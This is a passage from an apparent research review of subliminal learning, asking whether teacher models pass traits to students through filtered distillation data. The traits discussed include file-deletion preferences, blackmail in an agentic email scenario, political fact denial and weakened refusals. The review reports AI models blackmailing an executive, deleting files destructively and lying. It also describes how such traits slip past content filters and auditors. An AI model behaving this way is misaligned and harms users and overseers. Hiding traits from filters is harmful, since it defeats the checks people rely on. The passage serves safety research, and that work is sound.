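The uncertainty is greater for the cross-family result, which would matter most for the hidden-signal account because that account predicts that a student from another model family will inherit little. Qwen students trained on the Llama teacher's rollouts had an average deletion rate of 25.5%, against 16.2% for untrained Qwen. The three runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student's rate was far below untrained Qwen's. Dang and colleagues ran no format-matched control for Qwen. If the format affected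 Qwen as much as it affected Llama, it would account for 5.7 points of the 9.3-point increase, and a generic fine-tuning effect as large as in Llama's random control would account for all of it.

### Looking for the carrier

To find out what might have carried the preference, Dang and colleagues generated rollouts from both the deletion teacher and the original model, using the same prompts, seeds and filter. They examined the style of the text, the filter's selection, and the actions in the plans.

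The deletion teacher's plans differed so much in style from the original model's that a classifier using only word counts could tell them apart perfectly. The deletion teacher's plans were far shorter and always opened with a command, which the original model's never did. But the control teachers wrote in the same style as the deletion teacher, and their students stayed near the baseline for destructive first actions in the multi-turn setting, so style can't have carried the preference for deletion.

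*The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that even data from two neutral system prompts can differ in 8 to 40 measurable features. It therefore sets a noise threshold based on how much neutral teachers differ from each other, and counts a feature as a trace of the trait only if the difference exceeds that threshold.

The filter itself is a more interesting possible cause. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion teacher's rollouts in the three runs, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. As a result, only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts still had any rollouts from the deletion teacher, while all 60 did for the controls. The pattern of what is missing might therefore carry the preference. For example, the filter may remove the tasks on which the teacher was most likely to delete, and with them the student's examples of handling such tasks in a milder way. An auditor who checked each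 remaining rollout could correctly approve them all and still miss a signal that exists only in the collection as a whole.

If the paper lists its seeds in the same order throughout, the student with the fewest surviving rollouts (about 64) deleted most often, and the student with the most (about 244) deleted least often. Heavier filtering coincided with stronger transfer in eight of ten combinations of trait and model, but this is weak evidence (p = 0.109). The strength of the teacher's preference is also an obvious confounder, because a teacher with a stronger preference writes more rollouts that the filter will catch and might transmit its preference more strongly by any route.

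Selection doesn't seem to be necessary here, since the preference still transferred with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that selection can carry a trait in other settings, using subsets of existing preference data.

A cleaner design would train the control student only on the prompts that survived filtering for the deletion teacher. Tang and Yen did something close to this, keeping a question only if all their teachers had answered it correctly at least once. Every student saw the same questions and the effect of the teacher remained, so the choice of questions can't have carried it in their experiment. Selecting correct answers could still have affected which of a teacher's responses the student saw.

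The remaining possible explanation in the deletion study was that the student had copied the teacher's choice of actions. On prompts that had survived for both teachers, a classifier could distinguish the deletion teacher's plans from the format-matched teacher's by the sequence of tools alone, with a score of 0.73 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wording alone gave 0.85 to 0.88. But when Dang and colleagues ranked the actions by how drastic they were, the deletion teacher's surviving plans were milder than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that simply copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. The filter may have caused some of this difference by removing the deletion teacher's most drastic plans, but the difference still makes straightforward imitation a poor explanation for what the student did.

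Dang and colleagues concluded that they could not locate the carrier. They suggested that the text may not contain one, since models with similar weights may share behavior that the training data never expresses. This explanation is close to the one-step theorem, and it fits this experiment better than the owl experiments because the deletion teacher's weights actually differ from the student's starting weights. It would not explain a real transfer to Qwen.

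A teacher that learned to act destructively only after a trigger phrase passed none of this behavior on to its students. This result only slightly narrows what the carrier can be, because that teacher had learned the behavior less thoroughly than the main teacher, and a weak preference might not have transferred even without the trigger.

The failed search is also weaker evidence for a hidden pattern than it may appear, because word counts, tool sequences and a ranking of actions are crude measures of a plan. A set of mild plans could still suggest an attitude toward other people's files that these measures would miss.

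## Cross-family controls: changing the student's model

An experimenter can train a student from a different model family on the teacher's unchanged rollouts. If the student still picks up the trait, the data probably contains something that has the same meaning for both models. For example, Gemma and Qwen can both learn that tweed suggests Britain, but a quirk in how Gemma stores concepts should not affect Qwen.

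If the trait appears in the new student, its cause was probably visible in the text. This inference assumes that hidden patterns have almost no effect on unrelated weights, which the one-step theorem doesn't establish. If the trait doesn't appear, the cause was probably a hidden pattern. This assumes that the new student would have shown the trait if the text had conveyed it, which may not hold if the student can't perform the behavior at all or performed it just as often before training.

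### Three traits that passed between families

Conmy used this control in the 2026 experiments on inherited traits, picking students from outside the teacher's family. In each experiment, the teacher answered 20,000 prompts sampled to resemble the public fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, and the student trained on the answers with LoRA, usually in a single pass.

One of the traits was Gemma's despair under repeated correction. The teacher was Gemma 3 27B, and the student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. A judge model found the gloomiest passage in each of the student's replies and scored it from 0 to 10. Before training, Conmy also had a judge score the Gemma rollouts and dropped the 1,011 of 20,000 that scored 1 or higher. The student still averaged 0.68. Conmy then dropped any rollout flagged in at least one of three judge passes.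 This removed 1,988 rollouts, but the average fell only to 0.63, and the results of the training runs overlapped so much that the difference may be noise. A student of a Llama teacher scored lower than the students trained on either filtered set of Gemma rollouts.

These averages come mostly from mild remarks that score 1 or 2. The students' remarks are much less dramatic than Gemma's, although one student trained on filtered data produced the line "My mind is going around the drain".

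Conmy took the result as evidence that more aggressive filtering would not remove the trait, but it may support a narrower conclusion. The extra passes nearly doubled the number of rejected rollouts, and 93% of the new rejects never scored above 2 on any pass. Because the extra passes kept turning up borderline cases, they probably missed others, so the remaining data could still contain faint but readable gloom.

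The Qwen student also had some tendency to express frustration before it was trained on any rollouts. *Gemma Needs Help* cut off frustrated Gemma responses partway and had base and finished models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families continue them. The base models all continued with similar amounts of emotion. The families diverged only in post-training, the later phase that turns a base model into an assistant. Gemma's rollouts may therefore have preserved a tendency that Qwen already had, while Llama's rollouts trained it away. The teacher made the difference whether its rollouts created the tendency or only preserved it, but preserving a tendency takes only a small influence, which a weak hidden signal might provide.

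This objection is weaker for political censorship. When users ask Qwen 3.5 9B about Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, it refuses or repeats claims from state media, and a judge rated it as actively lying in about 44% of cases. Conmy trained a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters on Qwen's rollouts. On 90 test questions where honesty conflicts with the Chinese government's position, Llama denied about 1% of the documented facts before this training and about 35% after it.

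Conmy had filtered this data too, but a classifier looking for politically sensitive Chinese topics flagged only 4 of the 20,000 rollouts. The student must have learned to deny the facts from answers about other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be responsible, which would be a meaningful cue that a filter for Chinese topics would miss. For example, a habit of siding with official accounts might show in answers about any government. General effects of fine-tuning may explain part of the rise, but they seem unlikely to account for all 34 points.

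Blackmail transferred less completely. Anthropic designed a test scenario in which an AI agent with access to company email learns of an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. In the version Conmy used, the agent has an explicit goal of serving American interests, and the company's plans conflict with it. Gemma 4 31B resorts to blackmail in nearly every run of this version. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model already trained as an assistant. It blackmailed the executive in 7 of 150 runs (about 5%) before distillation and 116 of 450 (about 26%) afterwards. The rate varied from 21% to 31% across the three distillation runs, a much narrower range than in the deletion study.

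Fine-tuning in general can weaken a model's refusals, so part of this rise may have nothing to do with Gemma. But the rate fell sharply when another model answered the role-play prompts instead of Gemma, and a general effect of fine-tuning would not explain that drop.

In all three experiments, the trait reached a student with unrelated weights, and in two it survived a filter aimed at the obvious content. Conmy left the cause open, listing subliminal learning as unlikely and generalization from some less obvious trait as a candidate. Transfer between model families suggests generalization, but nobody has yet identified the sentences in these rollouts that teach a model to despair or to deny facts. Phantom transfer gives this inference firmer support, because it also works between families and, according to Feng and colleagues, human readers and model judges can often identify the hidden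 preference by reading the data.

### When the student cannot show the trait

Conmy first tried to transfer Gemma's tendency to blackmail to the Qwen base model that had picked up Gemma's despair, but the students blackmailed the executive in only 0 to 1% of runs, with 90 runs per condition. The Nemotron result shows that it would have been wrong, or at least premature, to conclude from this failure that the tendency travels through a hidden pattern that only Gemma models can absorb.

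The small Llama model also failed, for reasons that had little to do with Gemma's data. Conmy's training software could not give it a real email tool, so in the first version of the test Conmy just told it to call one. The student instead continued the inbox, writing up to 80 emails as all the characters and none as the agent it was supposed to be. Conmy then described an email format in the prompt, limited the student to one message, and told it not to impersonate anyone. The student stopped writing long runs of emails, but 28 of 60 responses degenerated into gibberish or stray formatting symbols. The untrained model's responses did not, though it engaged less with the scenario.

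One of the 30 runs with the goal conflict counted as blackmail. In that run the student proposed using the affair as leverage, then trailed off without sending anything. The estimate is also imprecise, since one in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Conmy reasonably concluded that the model was too small, and the scenario too far from anything it had trained on, for it to carry out the scenario coherently.

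The Qwen failure is harder to explain. Conmy read the transcripts and found that both students used tools inconsistently and both engaged with the scenario. This makes better tool use or reasoning a less likely explanation, even though Nemotron is a much larger model trained as an assistant. The students differed more in what they considered. One Qwen student set aside the emails about the affair as a personal matter and sent a single warning about the strategic implications. Nemotron students sometimes considered blackmail even in runs where they decided against it. Qwen may have lacked a disposition that Gemma's rollouts could build on, rather than the ability to write a threatening email.

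When a trait fails to transfer, the experimenter needs to check that the student could have learned it. The simplest check is to train the same student on rollouts that display the trait openly and run the same test. If the student still doesn't show the trait, its failure on the filtered data is not evidence about whether visible content or a hidden signal carries the trait. Conmy used Llama for the censorship experiment to avoid the opposite problem, a student that already has the trait.

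The measurement can also miss a trait that the student has acquired. Feng and colleagues found that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. They recommend using both kinds of question. This matters more when the student comes from another family, because it may answer short questions differently from the models the test was written for.

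### Number lists between unrelated models

Number lists are the best test of the other half of the inference, that hidden patterns transfer only within a model family. They contain no prose that could carry a faint cue, so if a student from another family still picks up the teacher's preference, transfer between families can't be a reliable sign of readable content.

The early results, including those of Cloud and colleagues, supported the inference. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers, using OLMo and Qwen each as the other's teacher, and found no transfer. Qwen students named their OLMo teacher's preferred animal less often than untrained Qwen did. The rate fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for cats, from 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs, and from 8.4% to 2.6% for tigers.

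Those last two drops are large, and a teacher's preference for dogs is unlikely to have caused the first. Training on number lists probably made Qwen less likely to name any of these animals. That could hide a small inherited preference, as distillation hid the inherited trait in Tang and Yen's Granite student.

Feng and colleagues later found a small cross-family effect with far more data. They trained Llama and Qwen students on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. The Qwen student named them in 57% to 80% of answers after training, depending on the LoRA settings. Each setting had only one training run, but two runs per student on 200,000 of the lists showed the same gap. Schrodi and colleagues had also reported a few modest cases of transfer between Gemma and Qwen.

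Tang and colleagues tested this systematically with small models whose training histories they could control. Pythia comes in several versions that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The OLMo models they used also differ in the text they were pretrained on. For each experiment, they fine-tuned a teacher to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, had it continue number lists, and trained students on 10,000 of these continuations. They then measured the probability that each student assigned to the animal's name across 50 new phrases.

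The researchers expected transfer between unrelated models to be rare, and an average over many failed runs could easily hide it. So for every pair of models, they trained students with 30 or more combinations of settings, usually on data from ten teachers. For each combination, they also trained a control student on number lists from the teacher's original model, before it had learned the preference. A student of the biased teacher counted as an exceedance only if it scored higher than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal.

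Some students will beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the "control" label among runs with the same pair of models and the same settings, then recalculated the highest control score and counted the students above it. They did this 20,000 times. The table compares the real share of students above the highest control score with the share exceeded in only 5% of the reshuffles.

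| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Chance level (95th percentile) | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 points |
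| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 4.2% | 1.9 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 5.9% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text collection | 37% | 4.8% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 4.1% | 2.5 points |

The gains in the last column compare each student with the control that had the same settings, and they cover only the students that beat every control. For Pythia models trained on an unrelated Pythia teacher's numbers, 0.8 points is therefore the typical gain among the 19% of students that did, not among all students.

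A preference for dogs passed less strongly from Pythia to OLMo than between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. The median gain among exceedances was 2.5 points from Pythia to OLMo, 5.6 points between those Pythia models, and 49.0 points within the same Pythia model. Readers could also get the opposite impression from the table, because its Pythia comparisons pool dogs, cats, lions and pigs, while its OLMo comparison used only dogs, which transferred more strongly than the other animals.

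"Starting weights" here means a model's random weights before pretraining. Two Pythia models that started with the same weights but were trained on their data in different orders no longer share weights when the student's training begins. The one-step theorem's condition therefore holds only in the rows for the same model, which have by far the highest shares and the largest gains. A shared random start still helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no detectable difference once the text collections differed.

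This is good evidence that number lists can carry a preference between unrelated models, but it has limits. The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, and none of the models in the table was trained as an assistant. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, though weaker transfer was detectable much earlier. Pythia and OLMo also split text into tokens in similar ways, which not all families do. The traits were preferences for animals, plus a smaller set of experiments with trees and colors. Tang and colleagues caution that other kinds of traits may behave differently, and a disposition to cheat on tests is a very different kind of trait from these preferences.

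In the same experiments, Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of one model's pretraining and found that passing on a preference and picking one up are separate abilities. Number lists from a Pythia teacher at step 85,000 gave later versions of the model a stronger preference than they gave the step-85,000 version. The strength of transfer was roughly the product of one score for the teacher and one for the student, adjusted for how close the two were in training. This formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia experiments. A student from another family may therefore pick up little because it learns such signals poorly from any teacher.

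### When the student learns from probabilities

The control seems to fail when students learn from a teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write continuations of ordinary documents while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. They screened the documents and the continuations for the animal. Students of related and unrelated Pythia teachers all picked up the preference, and sharing the teacher's original model gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears also transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairs from different families.

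But here the student had access to the meaning even though the text never mentioned bears, because the teacher's probabilities at each position included one for the word "bear". Words related to bears also appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens far more often than before it learned the preference. Tang and colleagues limited the training loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 tokens that name animals. Transfer from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one then almost vanished, while transfer between copies of the same model dropped sharply but did not disappear.

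As the original inference predicts, the part of the signal that reached a different model depended mostly on tokens with an obvious meaning, and a remainder survived only where teacher and student had the same weights. That remainder may still include words that suggest bears without naming an animal. An auditor of this kind of distillation has to inspect the probabilities as well as the text, because the text can look clean even when the probabilities contain a readable signal.

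### A matter of degree

Changing the student's family tests whether the link between the data and the trait exists in more than one model, not whether a person could find it. Most large text collections draw heavily on the same web pages, so separately trained models may learn the same odd associations between numbers and words. For example, a preference for cats could pass from Pythia to OLMo through a surplus of nines in lists of numbers, even though no reader would notice the surplus.

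The control is therefore better at ruling out accidents of one model's weights than at showing that a filter could catch the trait. The size of the effect also matters more than whether there is one. Of the 5,520 students in the comparison between Pythia and OLMo, only about 39 beat every control and gained more than 7.6 points, and the largest gain was 18.9 points. Conmy's Llama student went from denying 1% of facts to 35% after training with a single recipe. We can't rule out a hidden pattern, because the two measurements are different and the largest gain between unrelated Pythia models was 61 points, but the pattern would have to be unusually strong. The deletion study's Qwen students are much weaker evidence because they rose only 9.3 points.

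A large effect in an unrelated student is generally stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an experimenter initially considers meaning and a hidden pattern equally likely causes. They expect an unrelated student to gain at least 20 points in 60% of experiments if meaning is the cause, and in 3% if a hidden pattern is. If the student does gain that much, the probability that meaning is the cause rises from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.03), or about 95%. If it doesn't, the probability of a hidden pattern rises only to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.40), or about 71%, because weak students often fail for other reasons.

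Both causes may contribute to the same trait, and a single student from another family can't separate them. Training a second student from the teacher's own family on the same data helps. Feng and colleagues could call the effect in Llama weak only because they had the Qwen student for comparison. None of Conmy's three main experiments included a same-family student, so they can't show how much more of the trait a copy of the teacher would have inherited.

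This comparison still confounds shared family with receptiveness, because the student from the teacher's own family may simply be better at picking up signals from any teacher. An experimenter can correct for this by giving the trait to a teacher in each of two families and training students from both families on each teacher's data. If a student's gain in the trait is roughly the teacher's strength times the student's receptiveness, times a bonus when they share a family, then dividing the product of the two within-family gains by the product of the two cross-family gains cancels the strengths and receptiveness and leaves the square of the bonus.

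If the gains are 60 and 40 points within families and 30 and 20 between them, the ratio is 2,400 / 600 = 4, and belonging to the same family doubles transfer. If the gains between families are only 3 and 2 points, the ratio is 400, and belonging to the same family multiplies transfer by 20. A trait carried entirely by meaning should give a bonus close to 1. The multiplication rule comes from different stages of the same model's pretraining, so applying it across families is an extrapolation, and the ratio becomes unreliable when a gain is close to zero. Training the extra students is affordable, at least for small models. Conmy paid about $3 to generate the Gemma rollouts and $30 to train a student on them.

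## Content ablation: removing or fixing what the data says

Content ablation tests whether someone could have found the trait by reading the data, and it does so more directly than changing the student does. The experimenter keeps the same teacher and student, removes the suspect meaning from the data, and checks whether the student still acquires the trait.

If the student still copies the misbehavior, the removed meaning wasn't necessary. How much we can conclude from this depends on the meaning that remains, so the table lists the designs from weakest to strongest.

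| Design | What the experimenter does | Meaning that could still carry the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Drops responses that contain listed words | Any cue in other words |
| Model judge | Drops responses that a model rates as showing the trait | Cues too faint for the judge, or visible only across many responses |
| Token masking | Keeps listed tokens out of the training loss | Related tokens missing from the list |
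| Fixed meaning | Dictates what each response has to say | Tone and choice of words |

### What filters leave behind

Some studies of subliminal learning don't filter for the trait. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made two teachers, a Llama 2 model and a Qwen2.5 model, less likely to refuse requests by steering them away from an internal direction associated with refusal. Each teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts with and without steering. The researchers discarded repetitive and broken responses, and kept a prompt only if the teacher had answered it properly both times. They trained separate students on the steered and unsteered answers and tested them on 100 harmful requests.

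Their transfer ratio divides the student's change by the teacher's:

ratio = (student of steered teacher − student of unsteered teacher) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)

Under the strongest steering, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of the harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, against 6% for the control student. The student's 54-point difference from the control was 0.61 times the teacher's 88-point increase. The same ratio for Llama was 0.32, although 19% of that teacher's outputs had become incoherent. With milder steering, the Llama teacher complied with 45% of the requests and its student with only 5%.

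This is a useful measure of how much a student inherits, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A teacher that is less inclined to refuse may also add fewer warnings to harmless answers, or agree more readily in its first few words, and a student could learn from either. Hahm and colleagues showed with web agents how much the opening words matter for refusals. König and colleagues also did not include a control teacher steered in a random direction, so any disturbance to the teacher might have produced part of the effect.

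A keyword filter is a small improvement. It rules out only the words on its list, and someone has to guess which words to include. Draganov and colleagues used about a hundred patterns for the United Kingdom, and their filter still missed the tweed cloak.

A model judge can catch cues that nobody thought to list, but it misses those below its threshold. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists very mild examples of the trait first among its hypotheses for why filters fail. As a made-up example, suppose 2,000 of 20,000 rollouts contain a faint cue and the judge catches 90% of them. The remaining 200 make up about 1% of the training data, and we don't know in advance whether that is enough for a student to pick up the trait. Conmy's repeated passes for gloom kept turning up borderline cases, which suggests that such leftovers are common.

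A judge that reads one response at a time will also miss a pattern spread across thousands of responses. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda could still identify the trait in phantom-transfer data after filters had removed the overt references. A trait that survives filtering may therefore depend on a hidden signal or on meaning that the filter missed, and applying a stricter filter of the same kind doesn't show which.

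### Masking tokens in distillation

When a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, the experimenter can remove particular tokens from the training signal. Tang and colleagues removed animal names in their experiment with teachers that preferred bears. This sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same model but did not eliminate it.

The researchers masked 43 tokens, the single-token spellings of ten animal names, by deleting their raw scores in both the teacher and the student before converting the remaining scores to probabilities. The remaining tokens' probabilities still added up to one, and the training loss no longer depended directly on either model's score for a masked token such as "bear".

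Masking a token leaves the ratios among the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. If the teacher gives "river" a probability of 0.5, "tree" 0.3 and "bear" 0.2, masking "bear" raises the first two to 0.625 and 0.375. The student no longer receives the teacher's probability for "bear", but "river" is still five-thirds as likely as "tree". If learning to prefer bears also changed that ratio in the teacher, the student can still learn the change.

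Some of the remaining transfer could come from visible words rather than a hidden signal. The list didn't include words such as "cub", and some spellings, such as "Bears" without a space before it, stayed in the loss because the model splits them into two tokens. The main same-model comparison also used only three students of one teacher, although the researchers saw the same pattern with other animals and with preferences for trees and colors.

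Dubiński and colleagues avoided the problem of related words by choosing a trait that has none. They generated a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples of its behavior. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. A filter removed any text containing digits or words from the original task. At each position, the student learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, except any the filter would have removed.

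The student still partly learned the function. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line formula. A leftover cue is a poor explanation for this, because no ordinary word suggests the output of a random network. But the effect was weaker for two other random networks, and a student trained only on the teacher's sampled text explained none of the variation. That student did learn to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model almost never did.

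Listing the tokens that may stay is safer still. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. The students learned from number sequences, and the loss covered only the 29 tokens that occur in valid sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names or no name. Neither the sequences nor the masked probabilities contained any French or any names.

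The same study also combined a content filter with two other controls. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 everyday instructions, after a filter had removed anything about counting or spelling. A student built from the same model as the teacher rose from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. A Nemotron student, from another model family, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its own control. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn it. These results are stronger evidence for a hidden signal than the filter alone could provide, because a readable lesson about counting letters should have helped Nemotron at least a little.

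### Paraphrases with a fixed meaning

Number lists are very different from the prose that developers usually train on. Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could transmit a teacher's preference when the teacher did not determine their meaning. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 statements on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, then had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them.

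A system prompt told each teacher that it loved a particular animal and should "imbue" its answers with that love. But the paraphrasing instruction told the teacher to preserve the original intent and included the line "You are a lens, not a filter". A neutral teacher, the same model without a system prompt, paraphrased the same sentences.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal, such as "sharp", "cliff" and "vision" for eagles. The students were fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano, each trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. To test them, the researchers asked each student 50 questions about favorite animals 200 times.

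The researchers then repeated the experiment with sentences that insult the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". They left out the animal-word filter because these sentences had to mention the animal.

| Animal and sentences | Untrained model | Student of neutral teacher | Student of animal-loving teacher | Gain over neutral, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
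| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
| Owl, unrelated | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 |
| Elephant, unrelated | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf, unrelated | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |
| Dolphin, disparaging | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 |
| Eagle, disparaging | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 |

The gains for dolphins and eagles are large and unlikely to be chance. Those for elephants and wolves are small but statistically significant, and the gain for owls is not significant. Earlier runs with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, found no effect. The neutral teacher was a useful control because its eagle student scored 5.3 points above the untrained model, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed those points to the eagle-loving teacher.

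A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 4,000 paraphrases from each teacher in the dolphin and eagle experiments to check for faint cues the first judge had missed. It rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted. Among the disparaging sentences, the researchers found seven accepted paraphrases that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins and two for eagles. For example, "brutal predators" became "fierce hunters". Their count seems slightly low, since it left out an eagle paraphrase that changed "Unless I'm peculiar" to "Unless I am unusual in my appreciation". At the rate they found for dolphins, about 30 of the 10,000 training examples would contain a softened insult. That seems too few to explain an 18-point gain, but nobody tested this by training a student without them.

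Tone is harder to rule out. "Enjoy" appeared eight times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, while "harmony" appeared six times and once. Some words will differ this much by chance in a comparison of a whole vocabulary, and the researchers ran no significance tests. But both words were also more common in the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases, so a reader who noticed the warmer tone could not tell from it which animal the teacher loved.

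The teachers' enthusiasm alone might have produced the gains by pushing students toward popular answers, whichever animal the teacher loved. Consistent with this, the gains are larger for animals that were already more popular in the untrained model. Using a neutral teacher as the control can't rule this out, because it differs from the others in enthusiasm as well as in its favorite animal. A better control for the dolphin student would be a student whose teacher loves a different animal, such as wolves.

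The published figures limit how much this explanation can account for. If all five students trained on the unrelated sentences had simply become more enthusiastic in the same way, they would all give the same mix of answers. Assuming each answer names one animal, the rates for the five animals could then add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 117%. The neutral students' rates add up to 78.5%, so a shared effect could account for at most 21.5 of the 38.5 points gained in total. That leaves at least 17 points specific to the animal the teacher loved.

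The result with the disparaging sentences adds less than its drama suggests. Students of the neutral teacher were trained on the same insults, and their preference for dolphins and eagles stayed about the same. The insults therefore had little or no effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a hidden signal can overcome content that pushes preferences the other way. Gisler and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing is too mechanical a task to change a model's opinions. An opinion-writing task would be a harder test.

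The study used one model as both teacher and student, tested only animal preferences, and had no people check whether the paraphrases were faithful. But it is the best evidence so far that ordinary prose can transmit a preference even when an experimenter holds its meaning constant. Sycophancy would be difficult to test this way because a flattering tone is part of the trait. A paraphrase that preserves the facts but adds a little deference changes the very content the experiment needs to hold constant.

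### When removal weakens the trait

If the trait fades after an ablation, the removed content may have carried it, but an experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how this inference can be wrong. Their prompts contained 10 to 20 random numbers for the teacher to continue. Students saw these numbers during training but never had to predict them. Deleting the numbers from the students' prompts cut the average gain after ten passes through the data from 28.1 to 13.4 points across 102 teachers.

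The deleted numbers were random and the same for every teacher, so they can't have contained the preference. They seem to have helped the student interpret the numbers that followed. Editing a set of rollouts could weaken a trait in the same way without removing any of the signal.

The effect of an edit also varies between models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws at the teacher's frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in three small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. They also recount that transfer dropped sharply in GPT-4.1 nano when Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its responses. So shuffling that removes the trait in one model may not remove it in another.

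A placebo edit, which removes the same amount of data at random, solves both problems. If the trait fades just as much, the choice of content didn't matter.

### A preference without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used such a placebo on data that had no meaning to remove. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to continue lists of numbers, but took the replies from a random number generator in which every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely. There was no teacher, and the data contained no preference.

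Researchers first trained a student on all the numbers. For each number in the replies, they then estimated how much training on it would push the student toward naming a target animal instead of 16 others. To do this, they compared the gradient for predicting that number with the gradient for naming the animal. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the number also makes the animal more likely. They then trained a new student on the same lists but left 27% of the numbers out of the loss.

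Leaving out the numbers that most strongly disfavored elephants made the model name elephants 80% of the time, up from 17%. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54%, but rarely chosen animals such as snakes reached only 6% to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed. Leaving out the numbers that favored an animal reduced its rate to about zero, while leaving out numbers at random had almost no effect.

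This fits a suggestion from the debate over Draganov and colleagues' results that every training token shifts the student slightly and that these shifts normally cancel out. Here a selective mask was enough to stop them from cancelling. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by influence and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% along the ranking, so the effect was spread across many numbers and can't be explained by just a few.

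Which numbers worked depended on the model, and even on the random seed and the order of the training data, so an auditor couldn't compile a list of elephant numbers to look for. The method works best on models that treat a multi-digit number as one token. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why the method works.

The result shows that removing data can give the student a preference that no remaining example contains. An ordinary filter is unlikely to do this by accident, since the mask relied on the student's own gradients and random removal was harmless. But a filter aimed at a trait doesn't remove data at random, and the deletion study could not rule out that its filter's choices had passed on the preference.

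The same technique might make a better filter. Rankings from the untrained model raised the elephant rate to only 25% to 28%, but when Long and Paulo used them to leave out 27% of the numbers, the rate fell to 3%. A developer who already knows which trait to fear could in principle use such rankings to find the examples that promote it without reading them. However, Long and Paulo lowered a preference that the model already had, using data that didn't come from a teacher, so their result doesn't show whether filtering would stop a student from inheriting a teacher's trait.

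### Filters treat teachers differently

Filters also remove very different amounts of data from different teachers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one Qwen model to prefer owls and asked each to continue number sequences. Their filter accepted only digits, spaces and simple punctuation. Six of the eight teachers lost between 3.5% and 39% of their outputs, but the other two lost 97.7% and 98.5%. Most of these teachers differed from one another only in random seed, which also determined the 90 owl examples each one saw.

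A filter that removed 98.5% of 30,000 outputs would leave 450. Vo and colleagues trained students on all the outputs that passed the filter, so a student whose teacher lost that many had very little to learn from. One teacher answered mostly in words instead of numbers, and its student did not pick up its preference. Someone who looked only at the student might conclude that the filter had removed the preference, when it had mainly removed the training data.

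This is a particular danger because filtering may remove the most examples from the most blatant teachers. Their students would then show less misbehavior than those of subtle teachers, even if both teachers' remaining outputs carried an equally strong signal. Vo and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues avoided differences in quantity by training every student on 10,000 surviving examples. Tang and colleagues did the same, although their format filter kept from 17% to 61% of the outputs of six teachers with the same favorite animal.

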